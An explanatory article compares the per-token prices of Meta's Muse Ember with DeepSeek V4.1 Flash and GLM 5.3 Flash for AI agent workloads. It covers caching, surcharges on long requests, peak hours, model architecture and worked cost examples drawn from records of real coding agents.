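# Muse Ember's price compared with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash

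## The three models and how their use is billed

Muse Ember is a low-cost AI language model that Meta released on November 9, 2026. Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens of text sent to the model and $0.50 per million tokens that it writes. Meta aims it at AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many small steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An agent may call a model hundreds of times for one job, so small differences in price add up. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, compete for the same work, and anyone can download and run them. Which of the three is cheapest depends on how many tokens of each kind a job uses and on who runs the model.

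### The models

Muse Ember is the smallest member of Meta's Muse family. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) names the work it is for: tool calls, coding subtasks, routing, extracting information and parsing long documents. Its context window, the most it can take into account in one request, is a million tokens of text, images, audio and video, and a single reply can run to 512,000 tokens, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents*. The model is proprietary. Customers send requests to Meta's own service and cannot download the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Meta has not published how many parameters there are, and it was just as reticent about an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.1, whose size and architecture *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed as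 undisclosed. On December 8 Meta brought out a successor. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) puts the successor's cost per task at about half that of the November model, which the company now calls Muse Ember 1.0. (Muse Ember without a number means the November model.)

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, released V4.1 Flash on September 10, 2026. DeepSeek (2026) gives its size as 552 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment guide for vLLM, a widely used program that runs language models, that figure excludes 196 billion parameters of lookup tables and about 14 billion in a module that drafts text ahead of the main model. V4.1 Flash accepts text and images and has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. DeepSeek began phasing out its flagship, V4-Pro, in favour of V4.1 Flash and redirected V4-Pro requests to it from September 14. On October 17 the company published updated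 weights, labelled "1017", with the same architecture. DeepSeek reports that the update has better test scores and produces shorter outputs, which reduce the bill at unchanged rates.

GLM 5.3 Flash comes from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), Z.ai released the model on August 26, 2026, a week after an anonymous trial version appeared under the name Ox Alpha. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists 320 billion total parameters, a context window of a million tokens, a maximum reply of 128,000 tokens, and text, images, video and files as input. Z.ai served the trial entirely on Chinese AI chips and says that, after much tuning, their cost per token is comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia hardware.

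Both Chinese models carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them, including commercially. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *GLM-5.3-Flash* records the licence for Z.ai's model, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* records it for DeepSeek's. For V4.1 Flash, vLLM recommends at least 614 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can supply. Few customers own such a machine, so most will rent the model from its maker or from an independent host that sets its own price.

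### Tokens and the three rates

All three makers bill by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each charges three rates per million tokens. Fresh input is text that the model has not recently processed. Cached input is text that it has recently processed and whose intermediate results the service has kept, and it costs far less. Output is everything the model writes. The bill for a job is then a simple sum:

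bill = fresh input × its rate + cached input × its rate + output × its rate

Output is the most expensive, at four times the fresh-input rate for DeepSeek's model and five times for Meta's, because writing a token takes more hardware time than reading one. When a model reads a prompt, it can process thousands of tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It must write one token at a time, since each depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again at every step, so it spends much of its time waiting. A service can spread each fetch over many customers by batching their requests, but this doesn't eliminate the difference.

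The engineering of the two Chinese models reflects this difference. Z.ai processes prompts and generates replies on separate pools of chips, so it can schedule and expand each independently. DeepSeek's drafting module predicts the next five tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass instead of generating each token in a separate step.

Output also includes the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, documentation for a tool that connects programs to many models, states that reasoning tokens are billed as output tokens on Muse Spark 1.3, a larger sibling of Ember. A short answer can therefore be expensive. Customers cannot turn off reasoning on GLM 5.3 Flash, according to Z.ai's documentation. On V4.1 Flash they can turn it off or, when running the weights in vLLM, set its effort anywhere from 1 to 100. vLLM cites DeepSeek's finding that an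 effort of 60 to 80 recovers most of the accuracy of the maximum setting with well under half the tokens.

### Why agents pay for the same text many times

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the agent's software has to resend the whole record at each step: the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the files opened so far, and every earlier action with its result. If a job starts with 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the 50th request contains 118,000 tokens. The 50 requests total 3.45 million tokens, of which only 118,000 are new. In a long job, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

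Prompt caching lets the service skip most of the repeated work. As a model processes a token, its layers compute sets of numbers, called keys and values, which are stored in the KV cache and used to process later tokens. A service that saves this cache can load it when the next request begins with the same text, and process only what follows. The text has to match from the very beginning, so if an agent puts the current time in its first line, the service must process everything after it again. In the 50-step example, a perfect cache would cover about 97 percent of the input.

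Modal, a company that hosts GLM 5.3 Flash, assumes a similar proportion in its example of a live coding session, which has 3 million input tokens, 95 percent of them cached, and 75,000 output tokens. Modal charges a fifth as much for a cached token as for a fresh one, and cached input makes up about 59 percent of the 44-cent bill. If it charged a fiftieth as much and changed nothing else, that share would drop to about an eighth. So although cached input accounts for most of the tokens in almost any long job, it accounts for most of the bill only when the discount is modest.

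DeepSeek observes that charges for cached tokens often account for a large share of what agents cost. The company has an obvious interest in making this point because it sells those tokens very cheaply, but the price gap between makers is real. In VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...*, Franzen (2026) gives the example of an agent that rereads 500,000 tokens of cached text in each of 100 requests. Those 50 million cached tokens cost 15 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak rate and $25 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

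### How design lowers the cost of serving

A service can keep charging so little only if it can process and store tokens cheaply. The published designs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash show how they do this. Meta has released nothing comparable about Ember, so Ember's rates are the only public evidence of its running costs. That evidence is weak because a company can choose to sell below cost.

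DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Most of the parameters are divided into parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of these for each token. DeepSeek's router picks 6 of 384, and one further expert always runs. The number of parameters used for a token, called active parameters, largely determines the amount of arithmetic, while the total number determines how much memory the machine needs. GLM activates 18 billion parameters per token, about 6 percent of its total. DeepSeek's model activates 16 billion for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads. Based on active parameters alone, GLM needs more than twice as much arithmetic as DeepSeek's model to read a token and an eighth more to write one.

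DeepSeek reaches the lower figure by sending most of a prompt through only half of the network. V4.1 Flash has 40 layers. Normally a prompt has to pass through all of them, because each layer computes its own keys and values from the output of the layer below. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes an upper half that derives the keys and values for distant text directly from the output of layer 20. Only the last 128 tokens of the prompt still need the upper layers. For a prompt of N tokens, a network of L layers and a final stretch of w tokens, the work falls from

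N × L to N × L/2 + w × L/2

For a 100,000-token prompt, this reduces the number of times a token passes through a layer from 4 million to 2,002,560. The saving applies to fresh input, which agents keep producing because every tool call returns new text for the model to read.

A smaller KV cache also saves money. While a model works on a request, the cache sits in expensive, scarce fast memory attached to the chip. Between requests, the service can move it to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. A larger cache takes longer to move and reduces how many customers one machine can serve at once. In V4.1 Flash, only four layers compute their own compressed long-range cache. Most of the others read from those four, and the model stores the main entries at about 4 bits per number. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the part of the cache that grows with the prompt takes 890 bytes per token in fast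 memory, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed, and the copy in long-term storage shrinks to about an eighth. A full million-token prompt therefore takes up less than a gigabyte. According to vLLM, the number of requests a server can hold now depends on the model's weights and the number of simultaneous requests rather than on cache size.

Z.ai took a different approach with GLM 5.3 Flash, which has 34 layers of linear attention and 11 of sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. A linear-attention layer condenses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size, so its memory use does not grow with the prompt. A sparse-attention layer keeps a record of the whole prompt but uses only the tokens selected by a quick scoring step. Z.ai calculates that this design makes the cache 4.4 times smaller than that of the larger GLM-5.3. Z.ai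 also acknowledges that the cache is still slightly larger, per layer, than that of DeepSeek's previous Flash model, and DeepSeek has since cut its own cache to a quarter of its former size. DeepSeek's model is therefore probably cheaper to serve when an agent carries a long history. The difference is hard to estimate because Z.ai compared averages per layer at a common numerical precision, which do not translate directly into cost.

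### The planner and its subagents

Deutscher describes a setup in which a frontier model, such as Meta's flagship Muse Wonder, splits a user's request into smaller tasks and hands them to agents that run on a cheaper model. Meta says it optimised Ember to carry out those smaller tasks. (Muse Wonder also helped train Ember, though Meta has not specified how.) To review 200 supplier contracts, for example, the frontier model would write the instructions once, and 200 agents would each read one contract and return a short verdict. The frontier model would receive only the verdicts, so the history it resends at its own much higher rates would stay short.

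Early customers describe similar uses. In Meta's launch testimonials, the document company Box reports that Ember can score a contract clause by clause against a company's negotiating rules, and the founder of the coding-agent company Cline recommends it as a subagent for teams that want to cut costs. Because these are partners' endorsements, they are better evidence of Ember's intended use than of its performance. Developers can also combine models from different companies, running DeepSeek's or Z.ai's model under Muse Wonder, or Ember under another company's planner.

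The savings from this arrangement depend on the subagents' reliability as well as their price. Suppose a planner working alone would spend $1 on a job, and subagents can do 90 percent of the work at a tenth of the planner's rates. The bill falls to 19 cents. If the planner then has to redo a fifth of the delegated work itself, the bill rises to 37 cents. Halving the subagents' price would then save 4.5 cents, as would lowering their failure rate from 20 percent to 15 percent.

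## What the published price lists say

At launch, Meta charged less than DeepSeek or Z.ai for uncached input, the same as Z.ai for output, and slightly more than DeepSeek's lowest rate for cached input. It charged three times these rates for requests over 200,000 input tokens, which removed most of its price advantage. In December, with Muse Ember 1.1, Meta cut its rates by 30 percent and dropped the surcharge on long requests.

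The makers' list prices, in dollars per million tokens, are as follows.

| Model and conditions | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember 1.0, up to 200,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| Muse Ember 1.0, longer requests | $0.30 | $0.012 | $1.50 |
| Muse Ember 1.1, after the free trial | $0.07 | about $0.0028 (estimate) | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |
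| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 |

EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) gives Ember's launch rates. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) lists DeepSeek's off-peak rates, and LLM Gateway, a service that connects customers to many models, lists the peak rates in its *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* entry. In *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing*, Adi (2026) gives GLM's cached rate, taken from Z.ai's documentation. That rate agrees with the 80 percent cache discount that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists on its *GLM-5.3-Flash* page.

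The three companies' prices differ most on cached input. Z.ai charges seven and a half times Meta's launch rate and ten times DeepSeek's off-peak rate, while the highest fresh-input rate for an ordinary request is only three times the lowest. Cached input is 80 percent cheaper than fresh input with Z.ai, 96 percent cheaper with Meta and 98 percent cheaper with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's smaller cache may explain part of why it charges less than Z.ai, but the difference could also reflect their profit margins, which neither company publishes.

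### Long requests

Meta's launch surcharge applied to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens. Reading exactly 200,000 fresh input tokens cost 2 cents, but one more token raised the total to 6 cents. Output and cached input prices tripled at the same point, so a long prompt cost more even if it came almost entirely from the cache.

An agent could reach the threshold without a large document. If its first request contains 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the 92nd request is the first to exceed 200,000, and that request and every later one cost triple. The agent's software can stay below the limit by replacing old history with a summary, but this also costs money because the service must then process the summary and whatever follows it as fresh input.

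Above the threshold, Ember was at least as expensive as DeepSeek's model on every kind of token, even at DeepSeek's peak. It cost twice as much as GLM for fresh input and three times as much for output, though its cached rate was still 60 percent lower. The published rates for DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models included no length surcharge. Filling a million-token context window with fresh text therefore cost 30 cents with Ember and 15 cents with either GLM or off-peak DeepSeek. The surcharge applied to one of the uses Meta had advertised for Ember, parsing long documents.

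### DeepSeek's peak hours

DeepSeek's prices also vary by time of day and day of the week. On August 16, 2026, the company replaced the flat rate it had charged since May with peak and off-peak rates, according to *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026). It kept this system when it launched V4.1 Flash, saying that it helps balance demand. Each weekday has two peak periods, one of three hours starting at 01:00 UTC and one of four hours starting at 06:00 UTC. Together they total 35 hours, or about 21 percent of the week.

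In Beijing those hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., the Chinese office day with a two-hour lunch break. Offices elsewhere in Asia also pay the peak rate for much of the day. A nine-to-five day in India, for example, includes four and a half peak hours. The same workday includes two in Berlin in winter, three in Berlin in summer, and none from New York to California. The American peak falls in the evening and overnight, beginning on Sunday evening because it is already Monday in UTC.

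An American company that runs its agents only during office hours can therefore expect to pay DeepSeek's off-peak rates. A company whose agents run evenly around the clock pays about 21 percent more than off-peak on average, or roughly $0.18 for fresh input, $0.0036 for cached input and $0.73 for output. That cached rate is still below Ember's launch rate of $0.004. A Chinese company that needs answers during its own working day pays $0.30, $0.006 and $1.20 respectively, all well above Ember's rates for requests below Meta's threshold.

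### Discounts and changes since launch

Many AI companies offer a batch discount, a lower rate for work that can wait several hours. Neither EconoTimes's account of Meta's rates nor Adi's account of Z.ai's includes one. DeepSeek's off-peak rate serves a similar purpose, and DeepSeek advises customers to move flexible work to off-peak hours. Unlike batch requests, off-peak requests get an immediate answer, so an agent can use the lower rate for a job in which each step depends on the last.

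Z.ai offers an off-peak discount only to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan, which starts at $18 a month and is for use inside coding tools. Customers who pay by the token don't get the discount. Subscribers get weekly credits, which off-peak use consumes at half the standard rate. Adi gives the plan's peak as 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time on weekdays, the same as DeepSeek's afternoon peak.

At launch, Z.ai sold GLM 5.3 Flash at half price, charging $0.075 for fresh input, $0.015 for cached input and $0.25 for output. The discount ended at midnight Singapore time at the end of September 9, twelve hours before DeepSeek's new prices took effect. Articles from August therefore show GLM at half its present price. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis still listed the full rates of $0.15 for fresh input and $0.50 for output. Z.ai also waives its fee for storing cached text and describes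 the offer as temporary.

V4.1 Flash's September prices were much lower than those of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's former flagship. In late August paddo recorded V4-Pro's off-peak rates as $0.66 for fresh input, $0.022 for cached input and $1.98 for output. V4.1 Flash costs less than a quarter as much for fresh input, about a seventh as much for cached input and less than a third as much for output. DeepSeek had planned to redirect V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, which would have given V4-Pro customers the lower rates automatically. According to Yotta Labs, it reversed the plan before it took effect, so customers had to switch models themselves. DeepSeek did not change V4.1 Flash's rates when it published updated weights in October.

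Meta changed its price fastest. *Meta Releases Muse Ember 1.1 With Better Coding and Lower API Prices* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Meta released the new version on December 8, 29 days after Ember's launch. Version 1.1 is free through December 15 and then costs 30 percent less than the original, at $0.07 for fresh input and $0.35 for output. Meta also dropped the surcharge on long requests, so their price falls by much more than 30 percent. A single prompt with a million fresh tokens goes from 30 cents to 7.

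Though small, the new cached rate matters because cached input was the only category where DeepSeek undercut Ember on ordinary requests. If the 30 percent cut applies to cached input too, the rate is $0.0028, just below DeepSeek's off-peak $0.003. Ember 1.1 would then have the lowest list price of the three for every kind of token, at every hour and prompt length. If Meta left the cached rate at $0.004, DeepSeek would still be slightly cheaper for cached input outside its peak hours.

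### The same price as Luna and Haiku

Two American models already had the same headline price when Ember appeared. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, its small model, on September 22 at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Anthropic followed on October 7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost the same as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, as Willison noted in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Meta released Ember at the same prices a month later.

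Ember's launch price matched what its American rivals had just started charging, which was low by the standards of a few months earlier. According to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, in June at $1 and $6, then cut it to $0.20 and $1.20 at the end of July. GPT-6 Luna then halved the input rate. Woolf points out that, without the July cut, Luna would have compared worse than DeepSeek's V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Anthropic made its reduction in one step. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reported that Haiku 5.5 costs 90 percent less than Haiku 4.5 for shorter prompts.

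The published prices are hard to reconcile with Deutscher's launch-day claim that Ember "costs significantly less than the competition". On prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Ember cost the same as Luna and Haiku per token of fresh input or output. Its fresh input was a third cheaper than that of GLM and off-peak DeepSeek. Its output was 17 percent cheaper than off-peak DeepSeek's and no cheaper than GLM's.

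The comparison changes for longer prompts. Willison lists Haiku's rates above 100,000 tokens as $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, so Ember cost a fifth as much as Haiku between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Luna's rates don't rise until 272,000 tokens, when they become $0.20 and $0.75. Ember cost three times as much as Luna between 200,000 and 272,000 tokens. Above 272,000, it cost one and a half times as much for input and twice as much for output.

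The equality also leaves out cached input, where Ember may have had an advantage. In Woolf's timeline, OpenAI and Anthropic always set the cached rate at a tenth of the fresh rate. If they kept that ratio for GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5, the cached rate for both would be $0.01, two and a half times Ember's. But the ratio is not a safe guide, because Anthropic was adjusting its cached discounts at about the time it released Haiku. Rijo reports that in October it halved the cached rate of a larger model, Sonnet 5.5, to $0.10.

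Deutscher's statement makes more sense as a claim about cost per task. Meta had announced that Ember matched Haiku's best score on a group of benchmarks at about a third of the cost per task, and Deutscher reported this as "about a third the price". According to figures EconoTimes quotes from Meta's launch chart, a task cost an estimated $0.136 with Ember and $0.411 with Haiku, both at maximum reasoning effort. Haiku's surcharge on longer prompts may explain some of that difference, and the number of tokens each model used may explain much of the rest. Luna's cost was $0.152, about 12 percent more than Ember's, so "significantly less" overstates the gap. The per-token version of the claim became true in December, when Ember 1.1's rates went 30 percent below the two American models' short-prompt rates.

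### What the rates leave out

How much text a million tokens covers depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Willison ran the same long prompt through Anthropic's old and new tokenizers and found that Haiku 5.5 needed about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5, which he called a hidden price increase. Differences of that size would matter among the three models here. If Ember's tokenizer split a given text into 20 percent more tokens than DeepSeek's, Ember's lower launch rate for output would bring no saving over DeepSeek's off-peak rate. At 50 percent more, its price advantage on fresh input would disappear too.

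The saving from cached input also depends on how often the service finds the text in its cache, since it may have deleted the stored data. At Ember's launch rates, a customer whose input is 95 percent cached pays an average of $0.0088 per million input tokens. At 90 percent cached, the average rises by more than half, to $0.0136. The same change with GLM raises the average by only about a sixth, from $0.036 to $0.042, because Z.ai's discount is smaller. Cache misses therefore raise the average price proportionally more when the discount is deeper, and the price lists don't show how often misses happen.

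In addition to charging for tokens, Z.ai charges one cent per use of its built-in web search, the same price as 20,000 tokens of GLM's output. For an agent that searches at every step, these fees could easily exceed the cost of running the model.

The list price may not be what a customer pays, either. In August, as paddo describes, OpenAI offered a 50 percent discount through only two resellers and separately cut a list price for exactly three months. The price of a million words depended on the model, the reseller, the hour, the day, and whether a promotion was still running. The posted rates for these three models are still informative because they are public and differ by enough to affect a purchase, so paddo goes too far in concluding that posted prices no longer are. But a comparison of the rates should include their dates and conditions.

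The price lists also leave out speed. Artificial Analysis measured GLM 5.3 Flash at 52 tokens per second. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer takes more than three minutes. This may not matter for a job that runs overnight, but if a person or an expensive planning model is waiting for the result, a faster service can be worth a slightly higher price.

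## What the rates imply for typical agent jobs

At its launch rates, Ember is the cheapest of the three models for an ordinary agent session and for short routing calls. It is the most expensive for reading a long document once, because requests above 200,000 input tokens incur a surcharge. Records of real coding agents look most like the ordinary session, but with more cached text and far less output. With that mix, Ember usually costs a little less than off-peak DeepSeek if its requests stay below the surcharge threshold, and GLM costs two and a half to six times as much as Ember.

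### The formula and its main assumption

Let F, C and O be the fresh input, cached input and output of a job, in millions of tokens. The published rates then give these bills in dollars:

- Ember at launch, requests up to 200,000 input tokens: 0.10F + 0.004C + 0.50O
- DeepSeek off-peak: 0.15F + 0.003C + 0.60O
- GLM: 0.15F + 0.03C + 0.50O

Ember's bill at launch rates triples for longer requests, and DeepSeek's bill doubles at peak hours. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Anthropic adds a fourth charge for writing text into the cache. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai list no such charge.

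The calculations below assume the same F, C and O for every model, to isolate the effect of the rates. In practice these values may differ, because one model may write more than another to finish the same job, one tokenizer may split the same text into more tokens, and less of that text may be cached on one service than on another.

### Three example jobs

| Job | Ember 1.0 | Ember 1.1 | DeepSeek off-peak | DeepSeek peak | GLM |
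|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session: 100,000 fresh, 900,000 cached, 20,000 output | $0.024 | $0.017 | $0.030 | $0.059 | $0.052 |
| Document of 300,000 tokens read once, 5,000 output | $0.098 | $0.023 | $0.048 | $0.096 | $0.048 |
| A million routing calls, each 1,000 fresh and 100 output | $150 | $105 | $210 | $420 | $200 |

The agent session consists of many requests, each below 200,000 input tokens. It costs more than twice as much with GLM as with Ember, even though the two have the same output rate. Most of the difference comes from cached input, for which Z.ai charges 2.7 cents and Meta 0.36 cents. Fresh input adds another half a cent to the difference. If Z.ai matched Meta's cached rate and changed nothing else, the session would cost 2.9 cents with GLM, slightly less than with off-peak DeepSeek.

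A company with 10,000 such sessions a day would pay $236 a day with Ember, $297 with off-peak DeepSeek and $520 with GLM.

At launch rates, the document job costs about twice as much with Ember as with GLM or off-peak DeepSeek, and slightly more than with DeepSeek at peak. A customer could avoid the surcharge by splitting the document into two halves of 150,000 tokens each, which lowers the bill to 3.3 cents, less than either competitor charges. Splitting works for pulling names and dates out of separate pages, but it works badly if the model has to compare a clause near the beginning with one near the end.

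Each further question about the same document, with a 1,000-token answer, costs about 0.5 cents with Ember and 0.95 cents with GLM, because Ember's cached rate is lower even with the surcharge. After about a dozen questions, these savings offset Ember's higher initial cost. Off-peak DeepSeek, at 0.15 cents per question, stays cheaper than Ember however many questions are asked.

Ember 1.1 reverses the price order because it has no surcharge and lower rates. Reading the document with it costs 2.3 cents, less than half the price of either Chinese model.

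The routing job represents calls that sort a message or choose which tool should handle it. It is about the size of an ordinary chatbot exchange. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites median prompts of 750 to 1,050 tokens and median answers of 80 to 105 for such exchanges. With no caching, off-peak DeepSeek costs 40 percent more than Ember, and GLM costs a third more. But routing calls often begin with the same instructions, which can be cached. If 800 of the 1,000 input tokens came from the cache, a million calls would cost $73 with Ember, $92 with off-peak DeepSeek and $104 with GLM. GLM is cheaper than off-peak DeepSeek only when output exceeds 27 percent of cached input, which is rare in agent work.

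Every 100 tokens of reasoning before the answer add $50 to the price of a million calls with Ember or GLM.

### When DeepSeek undercuts Ember

On requests below the threshold, off-peak DeepSeek is cheaper than Ember at launch rates when

0.15F + 0.003C + 0.60O < 0.10F + 0.004C + 0.50O

Moving the fresh input and output to one side gives 0.05F + 0.10O < 0.001C, or

C > 50F + 100O

Cached tokens therefore have to exceed 50 times the fresh input plus 100 times the output. Even with no output, more than 98 percent of the input would have to be cached. The example session would need over 7 million cached tokens, but it has only 900,000.

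The condition is easier to meet late in a session, when the history is long and each step adds few tokens. A request with 1,000 fresh tokens and 300 output tokens meets it once the cached history passes 80,000 tokens. Off-peak DeepSeek is always cheaper once requests pass 200,000 tokens, so Ember can be cheaper early in a long session and DeepSeek cheaper later.

Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* gives an example in which an agent starts with 60,000 tokens and each turn adds 5,000 tokens of tool results and 500 tokens of output. Alderson assumes that the cache never misses. At the three models' rates, the first 20 turns cost 3.0 cents with Ember, 3.7 cents with off-peak DeepSeek and 9.2 cents with GLM. Ember's surcharge on long requests begins at the 27th turn. By the 100th, the totals are 57 cents for Ember, 22 cents for DeepSeek and $1.09 for GLM. Without the surcharge, Ember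 would also have cost 22 cents. Alderson found a similar reversal between two more expensive models. GPT-5.6 Sol was cheaper than Claude Opus 5 after 20 turns but 70 percent more expensive after 100, largely because OpenAI charges more for long requests.

With Ember 1.1, the 100-turn session costs 15 cents if Meta cut the cached rate by 30 percent along with the others. If Meta left the cached rate at $0.004, DeepSeek would still be cheaper off-peak for sessions in which cached tokens exceed 80 times the fresh input plus 250 times the output.

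For requests below the threshold, Ember 1.0 costs at most a third less than off-peak DeepSeek, when all tokens are fresh input, and at most a third more, when all are cached. The surcharge, DeepSeek's peak hours and GLM's cached rate can each change a bill by more than that.

### What real coding agents send

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main record has 3,723 requests and 993 million tokens. Cached input makes up 94.8 percent of the tokens and output 0.36 percent, or about 260 cached tokens for every output token. Almost all the rest is text that the service processed for the first time and stored, which counts as fresh input in the formula above.

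At Ember's ordinary rates, those tokens would have cost $10.42, compared with $12.26 for off-peak DeepSeek and $37.29 for GLM. But the average request contained about 266,000 input tokens, so many requests exceeded Meta's 200,000-token threshold, above which prices triple. If none had, the total input would have been at most 745 million tokens. It was 989 million, so at least 244 million tokens were in longer requests. Even if all of those were cached, tripling their price would raise Ember's bill to $12.37, just above DeepSeek's. The actual bill would be higher, because the output and the remaining input in those requests would also cost triple.

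The engineer could have avoided much of this by starting each task in a new session. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the cached text per request grew from 70,000 tokens at the start of a session to 372,000 at the end, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Most of the history in later requests came from earlier tasks.

Larger samples show a similar mix. TraceLab is a released record of 4,265 coding-agent sessions by 43 developers. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from it that 95.7 percent of the 54.9 billion input tokens were cached and that the models wrote 187 million tokens. For GitHub's Copilot coding agent, *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* cites a median request with 68,000 input tokens, about 63,000 of them cached, and 247 output tokens. In all three records, output is between 0.34 and 0.37 percent of input. The example session above uses 2 percent, which overstates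 a coding agent's output by a factor of five or six.

The cached share varies more. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a company using Claude Code had 99.3 percent of its input cached with Claude Opus and 86.4 percent when it ran a GLM model on its own machines. The comparison below applies the launch rates to all five sets of figures, with Ember's bill at its short-request rates set to 1.

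| Record | Cached share of input | Output per 1,000 input tokens | DeepSeek off-peak | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, from Vartziotis and colleagues | 95.1% | 3.7 | 1.18 | 3.6 |
| 43 developers, from *TokTier* | 95.7% | 3.4 | 1.15 | 3.8 |
| Median Copilot request, from *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* | 93% | 3.6 | 1.24 | 3.2 |
| Company running Opus, from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | 99.3% | 1.3 | 0.90 | 5.9 |
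| The same company running GLM | 86.4% | 5.6 | 1.33 | 2.5 |

DeepSeek is cheaper only for the company's work with Opus, and its advantage there is larger than the table shows. The Opus requests averaged about 480,000 input tokens, so most would probably have incurred Ember's surcharge. If all of them had, Ember would have cost more than three times as much as DeepSeek.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, lists each host's cached share on its *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* page. Weighted by traffic, these shares average about 90 percent. That is the same as in the example session and lower than in most of the coding records, perhaps because OpenRouter's figures include every kind of use.

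Cache reads can make up a much smaller share of the bill than of the tokens used. In the TraceLab data, they account for 59.5 percent of spending, so cutting the cached rate by 75 percent would save about 45 percent. Woolf estimates that the same cut would save 70 to 75 percent, but bases this on cache reads' share of what coding agents consume, which Woolf puts at 96 to 99 percent, rather than their share of the bill. At the rates compared here, cache reads would make up 78 percent of the TraceLab bill with GLM, 39 percent with Ember and 25 percent with off-peak DeepSeek.

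### Pauses, failed caches and subagents

A typical request recorded by Vartziotis and colleagues had 804 fresh input tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. DeepSeek is about 8 percent cheaper than Ember for such a request. But at ordinary rates Ember is cheaper for all the requests combined, because a minority had far more fresh input, which raised the average to about 13,000 fresh tokens per request.

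Pauses are one likely cause of cache misses, because services delete cached text after a while. *TokTier* reports that the average cached share in the TraceLab data is 96 percent when less than a minute has passed since the previous step, 70 percent after 5 to 15 minutes, and 17 percent after more than an hour. For the typical request above, a complete miss costs 2.3 cents with DeepSeek and 1.6 cents with Ember. One such miss in about a hundred requests cancels DeepSeek's price advantage on the others. This assumes that both services keep cached text for the same length of time. The TraceLab sessions ran on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so they don't show how long Meta or DeepSeek keeps it.

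A cache can also fail because of the agent's software. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran the same job on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash, with different agent programs. At list prices, the job cost $0.08 with the program pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The host found 92 to 98 percent of pi's input in its cache, but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. With pi's cached share, Claude Code's run would have cost $0.20. The experiment did not establish why the cache failed. The problem largely disappeared with V4.1 Flash, where Claude Code reused more than half of its prompt in 296 of 303 requests. The 23-fold difference on the same model is far larger than any difference between the three price lists, so a comparison of the models should account for the cached share that each service reports.

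Subagents usually do shorter jobs. The engineer in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* waited for 106 delegated subtasks, which took 1,334 requests, or about 13 each. The coding agents in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) also averaged 13 turns per session, with 94.1 percent of their input cached. At that share, Ember is cheaper than DeepSeek at any hour if requests stay below 200,000 tokens, which is likely in short jobs. Companies may find this hard to check in their own records. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the last request of each subagent, undercounting delegated tokens tenfold.

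### How tokenizers weaken the comparison

Each company builds its own tokenizer from sample text, with a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one takes several. Two tokenizers can give similar counts for English prose but quite different ones for Chinese, code or tables of numbers. If one tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens, the counts for fresh input, cached input and output all rise, and the bill rises by roughly the same percentage.

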